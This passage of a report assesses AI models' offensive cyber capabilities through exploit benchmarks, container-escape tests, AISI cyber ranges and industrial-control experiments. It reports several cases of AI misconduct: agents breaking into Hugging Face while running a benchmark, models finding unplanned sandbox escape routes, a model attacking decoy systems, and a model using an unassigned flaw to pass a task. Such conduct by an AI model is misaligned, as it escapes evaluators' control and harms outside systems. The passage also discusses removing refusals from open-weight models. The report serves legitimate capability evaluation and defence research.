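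Other attackers that month apparently didn't need an isolation flaw. At least nine platforms for AI developers, including Railway, disclosed incidents in October. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, found no single vulnerability behind them. Three of the companies traced their incidents to compromised credentials, and one of them, Zeabur, is shutting down as a result. Read and McCarthy also tracked two stolen keys for AI services. Somebody tested both within 30 minutes of the reported theft and later used one to make about 800,000 requests in 30 hours.

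An intruder with a supplier's credentials can reach many customers in the same way. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes an intruder who used credentials from an AWS account associated with Qubole, an outside supplier. Several Qubole customers had set up their own AWS accounts to trust that one, so the intruder could enter them and collect data and more secrets. The intruder used access the customers had granted, and nothing in the paper's description suggests that AWS's separation between customers failed.

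### What the largest providers do differently

Railway's shared build machines were much less protected than the hosts of a large cloud. AWS, for example, uses its own hardware and hypervisor. Saidi writes that even its most privileged operators must work through logged interfaces that give no access to customers' workloads, so stealing an employee's password should not expose a guest's memory.

AWS's new isolation engine, which the company has partly proved correct, also addresses the problem of layers that fail together. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through the engine to reach customers' data, so a mistake elsewhere should not be enough to expose a guest if the engine works correctly. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs, which would give outsiders a better basis for trusting them.

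The engine protects only part of AWS's cloud. InfoQ (2026) reports that more than half of AWS's new processor capacity uses its Graviton chips, but only the newest generation, Graviton5, has the engine. The proof also assumes that the hardware works correctly, which may not always be true. In June 2026, Google passed on a warning from Arm, whose processor designs many companies use, that some Arm cores could let less privileged code write to memory belonging to more privileged code. Graviton chips also use Arm designs, but this does not mean Graviton5 has the flaw.

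Large providers can also repair their hosts quickly. On 6 July, the day Januscape became public, Google announced that it was installing the fix on its hosts worldwide while customers' machines kept running. Five days later, Arnold still listed the fix as pending for every affected release of Ubuntu. Google had probably learned of the flaw before 6 July, because Kim had submitted it to a competition Google runs. Still, in the days after the announcement, a tenant on Google's cloud was better protected than an organisation running its own Ubuntu hosts with nested virtualisation switched on.

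These differences are a good reason not to treat a laboratory escape as a breach of Amazon's or Google's cloud. An exploit that works on a standard Linux host may fail on a modified one, and failed attempts may set off an alarm. Google monitors its hosts for attempts to exploit Januscape and reported no evidence of any against its customers. But Google's modified hosts still needed a fix for the flaw, which dates from 2010, and fast patching could help only after somebody had reported it.

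## How exploit-building is measured

Most of the successes described so far are single cases that somebody chose to announce. They show what a model can do but not how often it fails. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that every model attempts under the same rules, also counts failures, but its scores still need careful reading. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model scored 100% on one exploit-building benchmark, ExploitBench, and 42.4% on another, ExploitGym. Both start from known flaws and require a working exploit, so much of the gap must come from how the two tests work.

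### ExploitBench and its sixteen steps

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that Chrome, Edge and several other browsers use to run the programs in web pages. V8 also runs programs on servers as part of Node.js. Lee and Brumley chose it because it is widely used and unusually well defended. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws against the version of V8 it currently ships.

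The model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw, the developers' fix, and built copies of the engine with and without that fix, but no input that triggers the flaw. An attacker is in much the same position during a patch gap. The engine's usual defences stay on, but the target is the engine alone, without the further barrier that a complete browser would put around it.

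Lee and Brumley divide the work into 16 steps in five groups. The first two steps only require the model to make the engine run the faulty code. The next three require a visible effect, such as a crash. The next four require controlled access to memory inside the fenced-off area where V8 keeps a web page's data, and the five after that require the model to get beyond that area. The last two require it to redirect the program and then run its own code.

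A program, rather than an AI model, checks every step. To test whether an exploit can read forbidden memory, for example, the program puts a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. It repeats the check three times with new numbers and a new memory layout, and gives credit only if the exploit works every time. An exploit that works two times out of three gets no credit for that step, even though it might still be useful to a real attacker.

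In the spring, nearly all of the nine models that Lee and Brumley tested could reach the faulty code, which is unsurprising because the fix shows where it is. They often caused crashes too, but most got stuck soon afterwards. Only Mythos Preview regularly ran its own code, doing so on 18 of the 41 flaws at an average cost of about $204 per attempt. GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw, and only when using OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Mythos Preview completed one exploit by a method that Lee and the original exploit's author had discussed and rejected as too complex to work reliably.

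The intermediate steps separate models that would otherwise look the same. In the main runs, without Codex, eight of the nine models never ran their own code. But Gemini 3.1 Pro gained some controlled access to V8's memory on 16 flaws, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, did so on none.

### ExploitGym and its kernel tasks

ExploitGym covers more kinds of software. According to OpenAI, the updated version has 869 tasks: 502 on flaws in ordinary programs, 181 on flaws in V8 and 186 on flaws in the Linux kernel. The spring results come from an earlier version with 898 tasks.

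Unlike ExploitBench, ExploitGym gives the model an input that triggers the flaw but, by default, not the fix. Each target contains a secret string, called a flag, that only code with forbidden privileges can read. Submitting the flag proves that the model ran such code, and since every target has a new flag, the model cannot have memorised it. An AI judge then reads the record of the attempt to decide whether the model used the flaw it was given. There is no partial credit, so a model that gains full access to a program's memory but never runs code scores zero.

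The kernel tasks are the most relevant to this report. The model starts with a limited account inside a virtual machine and must gain control of the kernel to read the flag. The virtual machine is there only to contain the experiment, and escaping it is not part of the task.

Kernel flaws were also the hardest for most models. In the spring, GPT-5.5 solved 22 of the 193 kernel tasks and Mythos Preview solved 12, but no other model solved more than one. According to *ExploitGym*, kernel flaws are hard to exploit because other programs constantly rearrange the kernel's memory, many flaws depend on timing that the attacker cannot fully control, a small change in configuration can spoil an exploit, and a crash leaves little information about what went wrong. The standard defences were off in the spring runs. When the researchers switched them on and repeated the tasks each model had solved, 8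 of GPT-5.5's 22 kernel exploits and 3 of Mythos Preview's 12 still succeeded.

Mythos Preview scored 12 out of 193 on ExploitGym, but in Anthropic's own test it exploited more than half of 40 known kernel flaws. In Anthropic's test, the model chose which flaws to attack, could combine them with others and could take much longer. ExploitGym assigned the flaws, required the model to use them and stopped each attempt after two hours. Some of the assigned flaws may also be impossible to exploit. Anthropic's test is closer to the situation of an attacker who can choose a target, while ExploitGym is more useful to a maintainer who wants to know how dangerous a particular flaw is.

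### Partial credit and all-or-nothing scores

The scoring rule can change a result considerably even when the attempts are the same. Suppose a model runs its own code on 30 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws and completes 8 of the 16 steps on each of the other 11. Under the graded scoring that OpenAI uses, each of the 30 counts as 1 and each of the 11 as 8/16, or 0.5, so the model scores 35.5 out of 41, or 86.6%. An all-or-nothing score counts only the 30, which gives 73.2%.

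Suppose another model completes 14 steps on every flaw but never runs its own code. Its graded score is 87.5%, slightly higher than the previous model's 86.6%, but its all-or-nothing score is zero. The previous model is a much greater concern for anyone worried about attacks.

A graded score in the middle of the range is therefore hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded Astra, scored 78.5% on ExploitBench. That score is consistent with the model running its own code on as many as 32 of the 41 flaws or on none of them. Astra's 100% is much clearer. It requires full credit on every flaw, so at least one of Astra's five attempts at each must have ended with the model running its own code.

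### How GPT-6 Astra compares with GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI ran ExploitBench and ExploitGym without the safeguards that limit what ordinary users can get from its models. The table shows those results and scores from five other tests. FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench belong to Irregular, the company whose tests led Astra to the database flaw described earlier.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
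|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known V8 flaws, with partial credit | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | Exploit 20 recent V8 flaws | 39.0% | 5.5% (11.5% with looser limits) |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws, without partial credit | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Rediscover 183 flaws in two browser engines | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 pieces of software like those OpenAI uses internally | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
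| FrontierCyber | Attack real, current software and devices | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out attacks with many stages | 59% on average | 27% on average |

Astra does better than Sol on every test. Its lead is small on SEC-bench Pro, where Sol found most of the flaws, and very large on Sandbox Bench, where Sol found almost nothing.

In August, before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* described ExploitBench as the harder of the two exploit-building tests, because more defences are switched on. Yet Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench and a much lower one on ExploitGym. One likely reason is that nobody has working exploits for all of ExploitGym's tasks, so nobody knows how many of them are possible. All the models tested in the spring, including some with extra time, solved 239 of the 898 between them. Astra's 42.4%,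 or roughly 368 tasks, may be close to the real maximum or far below it. The overall score is also a poor measure of kernel exploitation, because the other tasks make up almost 79% of the total and a model could score 42.4% without solving a single kernel task.

In OpenAI's comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70% on ExploitBench and 22.0% on ExploitGym. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.4% on ExploitGym, almost the same as Sol, but that figure comes from Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards. OpenAI gives no exploit-building scores for Google's models. In the spring, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 12 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks and never ran its own code on ExploitBench.

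OpenAI released a newer version of Astra on 17 November, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports both versions' results on the Zero Energy cyber range, but those results cannot replace a score on any of the tests above.

### Tests on unknown flaws

FrontierCyber is less artificial than the tests built on known flaws. Irregular gives the model real software or hardware and a checkable goal, such as changing data an attacker should not be able to change. Irregular plants no flaws, and the model may use a known flaw or find its own. A FrontierCyber score therefore combines the ability to find flaws and to exploit them.

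The successes also differ in how much harm they could do, though each counts as one solved task. In one, Astra ran code on a database server. In another, it found that a phone app with permission to read text messages could also change and delete them. In a third, it ran code in a browser whose sandbox Irregular had switched off. A real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox.

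Irregular groups the tasks by how difficult it expected them to be. Astra's success rate was 63% on the "Easy" tasks, 30% on "Medium" and 39% on "Hard". Sol's rates rose slightly with expected difficulty, from 14% to 15% to 17%. Evidently, people's expectations are not a very good guide to how difficult a task is for these models.

This makes the top category, "Elite", hard to interpret. Neither model solved any of its seven tasks, but seven is too few to establish a limit on what they can do. A model with an independent one-in-five chance of solving each task would still fail all seven about 21% of the time. The result rules out that either model usually succeeds on such targets, but they might still succeed occasionally, which may be enough for an attacker.

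OpenAI's Sandbox Bench also uses mostly unknown flaws, and all but one were still zero-days when OpenAI published the results. Its 22 tasks involve three kinds of software resembling what OpenAI uses internally: runtimes, which execute other programs' code; parsers, which read files; and proxies, which control outgoing network connections. Astra broke four of the five runtimes, five of the 14 parsers and one of the three proxies, while Sol broke one runtime. OpenAI says that none of this software is its main protection, because containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines surround the runtimes. Sandbox Bench is a useful test of the first layer of protection, but Astra's score of 10 out of 22 does not mean that it could get through the other layers.

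CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and complete a long attack and recover when part of it fails. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios, compared with six for Sol. Irregular also gives its models a set of smaller tasks, some of which involve avoiding detection. Astra's success rate on those was 52%, while Sol's was 51%. Astra is apparently much better than Sol at building exploits but hardly any better at hiding them. That is somewhat reassuring for cloud providers, which monitor their machines closely, but less so for a clinic with nobody to read the alerts.

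### Remembered flaws

People write about security flaws in detail once a fix is out, and these accounts end up in the text that models learn from. A benchmark made of old flaws may therefore partly measure memory, a problem researchers call contamination. OpenAI found a clear example in Astra's perfect ExploitBench score. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different known flaw in the engine and used it to run its own code. ExploitBench gave full credit for this, but ExploitGym's judge would probably have marked it as a failure because Astra did not use the assigned flaw.

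Lee and Brumley tried to prevent the crudest kind of copying by having the grader change the memory layout. A published exploit may contain memory addresses that were right on its author's machine, and these stop working when the layout changes. In the main runs, the models submitted 429 programs with fixed addresses, and none earned credit for them. A model can still remember a technique or that another flaw exists, and Lee and Brumley do not claim to have ruled this out. They compare it to a human researcher drawing on past work.

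When a score is used to judge the danger to unpatched machines, it doesn't matter if the model remembers an old flaw, because it can still use that flaw to attack them. But remembering makes the score too high as a measure of how the model would handle a flaw that nobody has written about.

To answer the latter question, OpenAI built its refreshed version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%. The refreshed test is also harder in other ways, so the whole fall shouldn't be put down to memory. It includes official releases of Chrome as well as the engine alone, and some of its flaws may not allow code execution. The scoring also seems to differ. With one pass or fail for each of 20 flaws, every score would be a multiple of 5%, so 39.0% is presumably an average over repeated attempts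 and not the best of five.

The comparison with Sol is more informative because it suggests that Astra's lead did not come mainly from memory. Astra scored more than three times as high as Sol on flaws too recent to remember, even when Sol had looser limits. A lead that came mainly from memory should have shrunk on those flaws. Astra also used two zero-days during this test, which it could not have remembered from published accounts. Memory probably raised its score on the original ExploitBench, but Astra can also build exploits without it.

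Another way to avoid contamination is to write new programs and keep them private. SRE-Bench uses 19 such programs, compiled into 262 versions without source code. The model has to work out how each one functions, as an attacker would first have to do with closed-source software. Astra solved 88.0% in a single attempt, compared with 55.9% for Sol. Working out how a program functions is a separate skill from exploiting it, but private programs could also protect an exploitation test from contamination.

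### Refusals and early exits

Some attempts fail because of refusals or safety filters rather than a lack of ability. During the ExploitGym tests in the spring, GPT-5.4 refused to continue for safety reasons 36 times and GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, did so 23 times, even though the researchers had arranged for the companies' filters to be off. When the researchers switched OpenAI's normal filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88.2% of its attempts before the model had used a single tool, and the rest got no further than initial exploration.

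Those blocked attempts are good evidence of how the filters perform, but they don't show what the model could do without them. A score with safeguards on estimates the risk from ordinary users who accept the model's refusals, while a score with safeguards off is a better guide to the risk from someone who steals a model, gets round its filters, or downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals.

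Giving up early looks much the same in the results. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks, fewer than half as many as the older Opus 4.6, because it often decided after a short look that a flaw could not be exploited. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop in tests of whether models could break out of containers. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts and the newer GPT-5.2 in 27%. In 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 quit before using up its budget. The researchers suspect that a change in training had weakened its skills as an agent, but they could not check this.

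### Time limits and repeated attempts

Every benchmark needs a limit, or a model could keep trying indefinitely. Lee and Brumley allow 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking followed by one use of a tool. They argue that a spending limit would penalise models with high prices, and a time limit would penalise models whose provider is slow that day. But a turn limit penalises models that work in many small steps. OpenAI found that the 300-turn limit was responsible for Sol's score of 5.5% on the refreshed ExploitBench. With looser limits, Sol scored 11.5%, which reduces Astra's score from about seven times Sol's to a little over three times.

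Longer time limits help some models more than others. When ExploitGym extended the limit from two hours to six, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after several hours. A short test can therefore understate the gap between strong and weak models.

This may explain why GPT-5.5's score on ExploitGym nearly doubled between spring and June. In the spring, it solved 120 of the 898 tasks, or 13.4%. In June, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported its score as 25.95%. GPT-5.5 had run out of time on 36% of the tasks in the earlier test, so a longer limit could account for much of the rise, although other settings may have changed too. Comparing one model's June score with another's spring score could easily make the weaker model look stronger.

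Limits on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, have a similar effect. Marchand and colleagues found that success rose fairly steadily each time they multiplied the number of tokens. They warn that a model's failure to break out under a low limit does not show that it is unable to do so.

The number of attempts matters just as much. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of exploiting a flaw on each independent attempt. The chance that it fails three times in a row is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so it has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. With five attempts, this rises to 92%. Lee and Brumley report the best of three attempts and OpenAI the best of five, so OpenAI's method gives a somewhat higher score for the same ability.

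Counting only a model's best attempt is reasonable if an attacker can keep trying, for example by testing exploits on a private copy of open-source software, but it is misleading if a failed attempt would reveal the attacker, for example by crashing a cloud host.

Encouraging a model during a run can raise or lower its score. In a separate set of runs, Lee and Brumley's software sent the models short messages, such as requests to submit what they had or to continue when they stopped early. With these messages, GPT-5.5 gained controlled access to V8's memory on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8, and many more of its runs ended early because of technical errors.

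### Weak graders and unplanned routes

A grader may also accept incorrect submissions or reject correct ones. In SEC-bench Pro, models must find flaws in two browser engines and submit an input that demonstrates each. The public grader runs the input on versions of the engine with and without the fix, then tries to determine whether the input triggers the intended flaw. OpenAI found that this grader often could not trace a fault to the right part of the code, which capped scores. The company added an AI agent to investigate the cause of faults, so Astra's 85.4% is not directly comparable with scores from the public grader, including the 63.1% that Neowin gives for GPT-5.5.

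An AI judge can be wrong too, so ExploitGym compared the verdicts of two AI judges with those of human experts on 58 attempts. One judge agreed with the experts every time, and the other disagreed twice. The sample is small, but it suggests that errors are far too rare to change the ranking of the models.

The definition of success affects the score much more than the judge's mistakes do. Mythos Preview captured the flag on 226 of ExploitGym's tasks, but only 157 counted, because on the other 69 it got in by some route other than the assigned flaw. GPT-5.5 lost 90 of its 210 flags for the same reason. The strict count is the right measure of how exploitable a particular flaw is. An administrator might reasonably care more about the higher figure, because it includes successful intrusions by any route.

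In another of OpenAI's tests, models look for flaws in a program and earn points for finding severe flaws, providing a working demonstration and writing a good report. The security model GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than the general-purpose Sol. OpenAI believes this was because the security model sometimes wrote shorter and less detailed reports, not because it was worse at finding flaws.

Some models have looked for ways round the test itself. Marchand and colleagues found four unplanned escape routes while developing their container tasks, two of which used default login details they had left on the surrounding virtual machine. They closed these routes and checked the records of successful escapes for any others.

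In the most serious case, according to OpenAI, agents broke into Hugging Face in July while running ExploitGym. The updated version of the benchmark keeps the test environment offline throughout to prevent cheating and make a real escape harder. OpenAI also built a test that places decoy systems next to ExploitGym's hardest tasks. Without its safeguards, Sol went after the decoys in about half of the runs, while Astra never did.

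### What is missing for hypervisors and databases

None of the tests described here gives a separate score for virtual machine escape or database takeover. Irregular's FrontierCyber includes database software but groups its results by difficulty, so they don't show how often Astra succeeded against databases.

SandboxEscapeBench, a container benchmark by Marchand and colleagues, is the closest substitute for a hypervisor test. Each of its 18 tasks contains a known weakness that the researchers planted. Four tasks involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight involve the software that runs containers or its settings, and six involve the kernel. The model starts inside a container, usually as root, and has to read a flag on the host machine. Marchand and colleagues explicitly exclude hypervisor escapes.

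In the original tests, no model solved any task in the two hardest categories. Within two months, Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once in five attempts. The newer models had 100 million tokens for each attempt, 40 times as many as the models in the original tests, so part of the improvement comes from the larger token allowance. In all 14 of its failed attempts, Mythos Preview crashed its sandbox. The researchers count a crash as a failure on the grounds that it would attract attention and stop the agent in a real system.

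These results provide little evidence about hypervisors, the barrier many security advisers recommend. Marchand and colleagues cite the NCSC's advice that hypervisor isolation should be the minimum, with container restrictions inside it. The public evidence on how well hypervisors resist AI models therefore consists mainly of individual cases, such as the Trail of Bits experiment on one developer's machine and the pwn.ai team's work on PwnEscape. These cases show that escape is possible, but they don't provide a success rate.

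A hypervisor benchmark would be awkward to build because the virtual machine being tested needs a stronger barrier around it. SandboxEscapeBench can test containers safely because each one runs inside a virtual machine. For a hypervisor test, the safest setup would probably be an isolated physical computer that could restart itself whenever the model froze it. Google's kvmCTF already runs a similar contest for people, so such a benchmark is plausible.

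A database benchmark should be easier to build. Researchers could give the model an ordinary account and put one flag in a table that the account is not allowed to read, another where only the database administrator can see it, and a third in a file on the server. Each flag would match one of the three kinds of database takeover, and a simple program could check all three.

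## Attacks on whole networks and critical infrastructure

A working exploit usually gives an attacker access to one machine, often not the one that holds what the attacker wants. An intruder who takes over the clinic's web application may be after the patients' records, but those are on another server, which may accept connections from only a few machines. The intruder also starts without knowing how the network is laid out. Evaluators use cyber ranges to test how well a model handles these obstacles.

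### What a range adds

Unlike an exploit benchmark, where researchers choose the target, a range gives the model only a goal and a starting point. The model must choose a route through machines it has never seen, use what it finds on one to get into the next, and recognise when an approach has failed. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that AISI builds ranges to test these abilities because a real attack can involve dozens of steps on several machines and take human experts days or weeks.

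A model that usually succeeds at each step of an attack can still be unlikely to finish a long one. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model has a 95% chance of success at each, and one failure ends the attempt. The model then finishes about 19% of the time (0.95^32). If it can notice a failed step and try one other way, also with a 95% chance, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole attack about 92% of the time, almost five times as often. The real benefit of a second try is smaller, because steps are not independent and a model that has misunderstood the network may fail twice for the same reason. Testing a model on a single flaw hardly measures its ability to recover from failed steps.

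The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small company network, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, but even 16 steps could be a serious intrusion in a real company. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

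The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company's network. Its defences are weak, its builders deliberately left a way through, and the model starts with access to the network, so AISI built harder ranges.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's NCSC helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate sets of Windows accounts and machines, for office work, administration and research. The protections include a workstation reserved for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors individual machines for malicious activity. A model had to find its own attack route because AISI had not planted one.

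The model started on an attacker's machine connected to the network, with no company account and no internet access. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research machines, and it received no advice on how to do so.

Constantin reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November 2026, and that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), an unrelated technical fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different instructions might have changed the result.

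GPT-6.2 Astra was also much faster than GPT-6 Astra. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run, also by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. AISI had spent five months building the range. Some news coverage compared that with the five-hour run, but Thesis9 points out that building a test and passing it are different tasks.

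The model succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 100%. A model with a 78% success rate would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12. Even that rate is high enough for an attacker to count on the model on this network.

A model could get through the earlier ranges by applying known techniques in the right order, but in Zero Energy both versions of Astra had to do original security research. They drew on cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems and network protocols, and combined what they learned on different machines. AISI considers this good support for the "Critical" rating that OpenAI gave both models.

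The table compares Zero Energy with AISI's two earlier ranges. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment.

| Range | What it simulates | Planted route | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network, in 32 steps | Yes | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, a newer version of it 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
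| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system, in 7 steps | Yes | Mythos Preview none, a newer version of it 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network | No | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

AISI cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the table doesn't show a rate of progress. The institute had expected the new range to remain difficult for much longer and has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year.

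### A head start and no defenders

A mistake in the range's router configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence of what a model can do inside a network than of whether it can get in. The next version will test the two starting points separately.

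Zorz lists several other limits. The Windows machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A Windows feature that uses virtualisation to protect passwords was off because it did not work well on virtual machines. That probably made the network easier to attack, since stolen passwords are a common way of moving between Windows machines. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users. Thesis9 argues that a smaller network offers fewer ways in but is simpler to navigate. OpenAI's usual safeguards were also off.

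The lack of defenders probably matters more than any of these. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but nobody read the alerts or responded to them, so the models didn't have to avoid setting them off. The results therefore don't show whether the models could have avoided detection or kept their access once somebody noticed them.

Testers from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) simulated attacks on a water facility and a government organisation, and got initial access to both. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that the water facility quickly detected and blocked them, while the government organisation received security alerts but failed to act on them. Two organisations are too few to generalise from, and the exercise did not test an AI attacker. But the results suggest that defenders can stop attackers who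 have already gained access, and that an organisation with monitoring software may not have anyone acting on its alerts.

An attack's speed also matters because defenders need time to detect and stop it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took less than the six and a half hours that passed before an alert reached an engineer at Railway in October. Its median run took well under the 26 hours that Railway needed to remove the attacker, though GPT-6 Astra's did not. The comparison is rough because the two networks are very different, and a model that had to stay hidden would presumably work more slowly.

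AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering it could all improve them, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. AISI's description is fair for the models' ability on this network, but the results don't set a minimum for what the models would achieve against a company with a good security team, because none of the runs included one.

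### Office computers and the computers that run equipment

Critical infrastructure means the services a country cannot do without for long, such as power, water, health care, finance, transport and communications. A company that provides one of these services usually has an ordinary office network for email, bills and staff records, known as information technology (IT). If the company also runs physical equipment, it has a second set of computers to control that equipment, known as operational technology (OT).

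Programmable logic controllers handle much of that control. AFCEA, an American defence technology association, describes them as specialised industrial computers. They read data from sensors and use it to operate equipment such as electrical breakers and gas valves. At a waterworks, a controller might start a pump when the level in a tank falls.

An intruder in the office network can steal data or lock staff out of their files, but one who reaches the controllers may be able to change what the equipment does. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025) explains that such an attacker could also falsify sensor readings, and that monitoring only network traffic can miss this. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that damaged machines in Iran's nuclear programme. Operators used to keep the office and control networks further apart but increasingly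 connect them, so an intruder in the office network may be able to reach the equipment.

Operational technology is also harder to repair. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) explains that many operators are short of staff and money, and that testing or upgrading a system can interrupt a service people need. The patch gap is therefore likely to be long. Some industrial systems react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack could stop them. A crash, which counted as a failed attempt in SandboxEscapeBench, might itself be the damage at a pumping station.

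### Where shared cloud services come in

The harm a flaw in a shared cloud could do depends on what an operator keeps there. A water company whose controllers are on its own sites could probably keep pumping if its cloud provider failed. It might lose its billing system, staff logins and remote monitoring, and engineers might have to check equipment in person. An attacker who took over those cloud systems would still have to get from them to the controllers.

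Attacks on data can disrupt health care and finance more directly than other sectors because much of the service is information. A hospital that cannot see its patients' allergies or test results may have to postpone operations, and a bank that cannot trust its record of accounts cannot safely make payments. A database takeover could therefore do serious harm without the attacker touching any industrial equipment. Changing records might be worse than stealing them, since a doctor may act on a false test result before anyone notices the error.

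Operators also depend on shared systems they didn't choose. AISI, as quoted by Zorz, observes that most organisations rely on cloud services to manage logins, provide ready-made software and run security tools. For example, a water company that uses Microsoft's Entra ID for staff logins depends on Cosmos DB, which has a history of cross-customer flaws, even if the company has never bought a Cosmos DB database.

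AISI's observation covers organisations in general, so it does not show how many power stations or waterworks would stop if a large cloud failed. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a consultancy's summary of audits by the US energy regulator, gives slightly more specific evidence on shared control. It reports that affiliates and vendors held combined control of several companies' power generation, and that some shared control centres were rated "low impact". These arrangements may not involve shared cloud computing, but the risk is similar to that of 1,000 clinics on one service. A break-in at one vendor could affect every generator it controls, even if each seems too small to matter by itself.

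### Tests on industrial systems

Mythos Preview's early failure on Cooling Tower was weak evidence that it couldn't attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the part of the range that simulates office systems and had little chance to attack the industrial controls. AISI later tested a newer version, which completed the range in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that this version was the first model to complete both ranges.

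By October, models were moving real equipment in a laboratory. The American consulting firm Booz Allen gave AI agents eight scenarios in an isolated industrial lab, using systems the agents had not seen before. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that they met every objective and changed their approach when something blocked them. In one case, they went from a break-in at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

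Cooling Tower is a simulation, so Booz Allen's test adds evidence that agents can produce physical effects. But the perfect score suggests that the scenarios were too easy to show the agents' limits, and moving a machine does not necessarily damage it or endanger people. Real plants may have safety devices that stop a process when a temperature or pressure goes too high, whatever the controller commands. A fair test of how much harm an agent could do would need to include these devices.

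The security company Frenos tested a narrower ability, planning an attack. Its researchers gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to put together the steps needed to achieve a particular objective. Of the nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 called for a complete plan. According to Sabin, three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that the researchers considered frontier models succeeded in between 17.9% and 31.9% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2%, and the best American one in 5.2%.

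It is odd for models of supposedly similar ability to score 90% and 20%. Refusals might explain part of the gap, as they did on some exploit tests, or some of the models may know less about industrial equipment. Frenos did not name any of the models, so outsiders cannot check either explanation. The 36.2% is perhaps the most worrying figure, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals. However, a plan that looks right may still fail on real machines. Frenos's chief technology officer thinks a better set-up could have raised the scores.

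Jones (2026) reported in September, in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, that Claude could help attackers develop strategies against controllers used by water utilities and other industries. Defenders can use the same ability. Working with Anthropic, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. This took far less time than a human expert would have needed, which could let operators test their defences more often.

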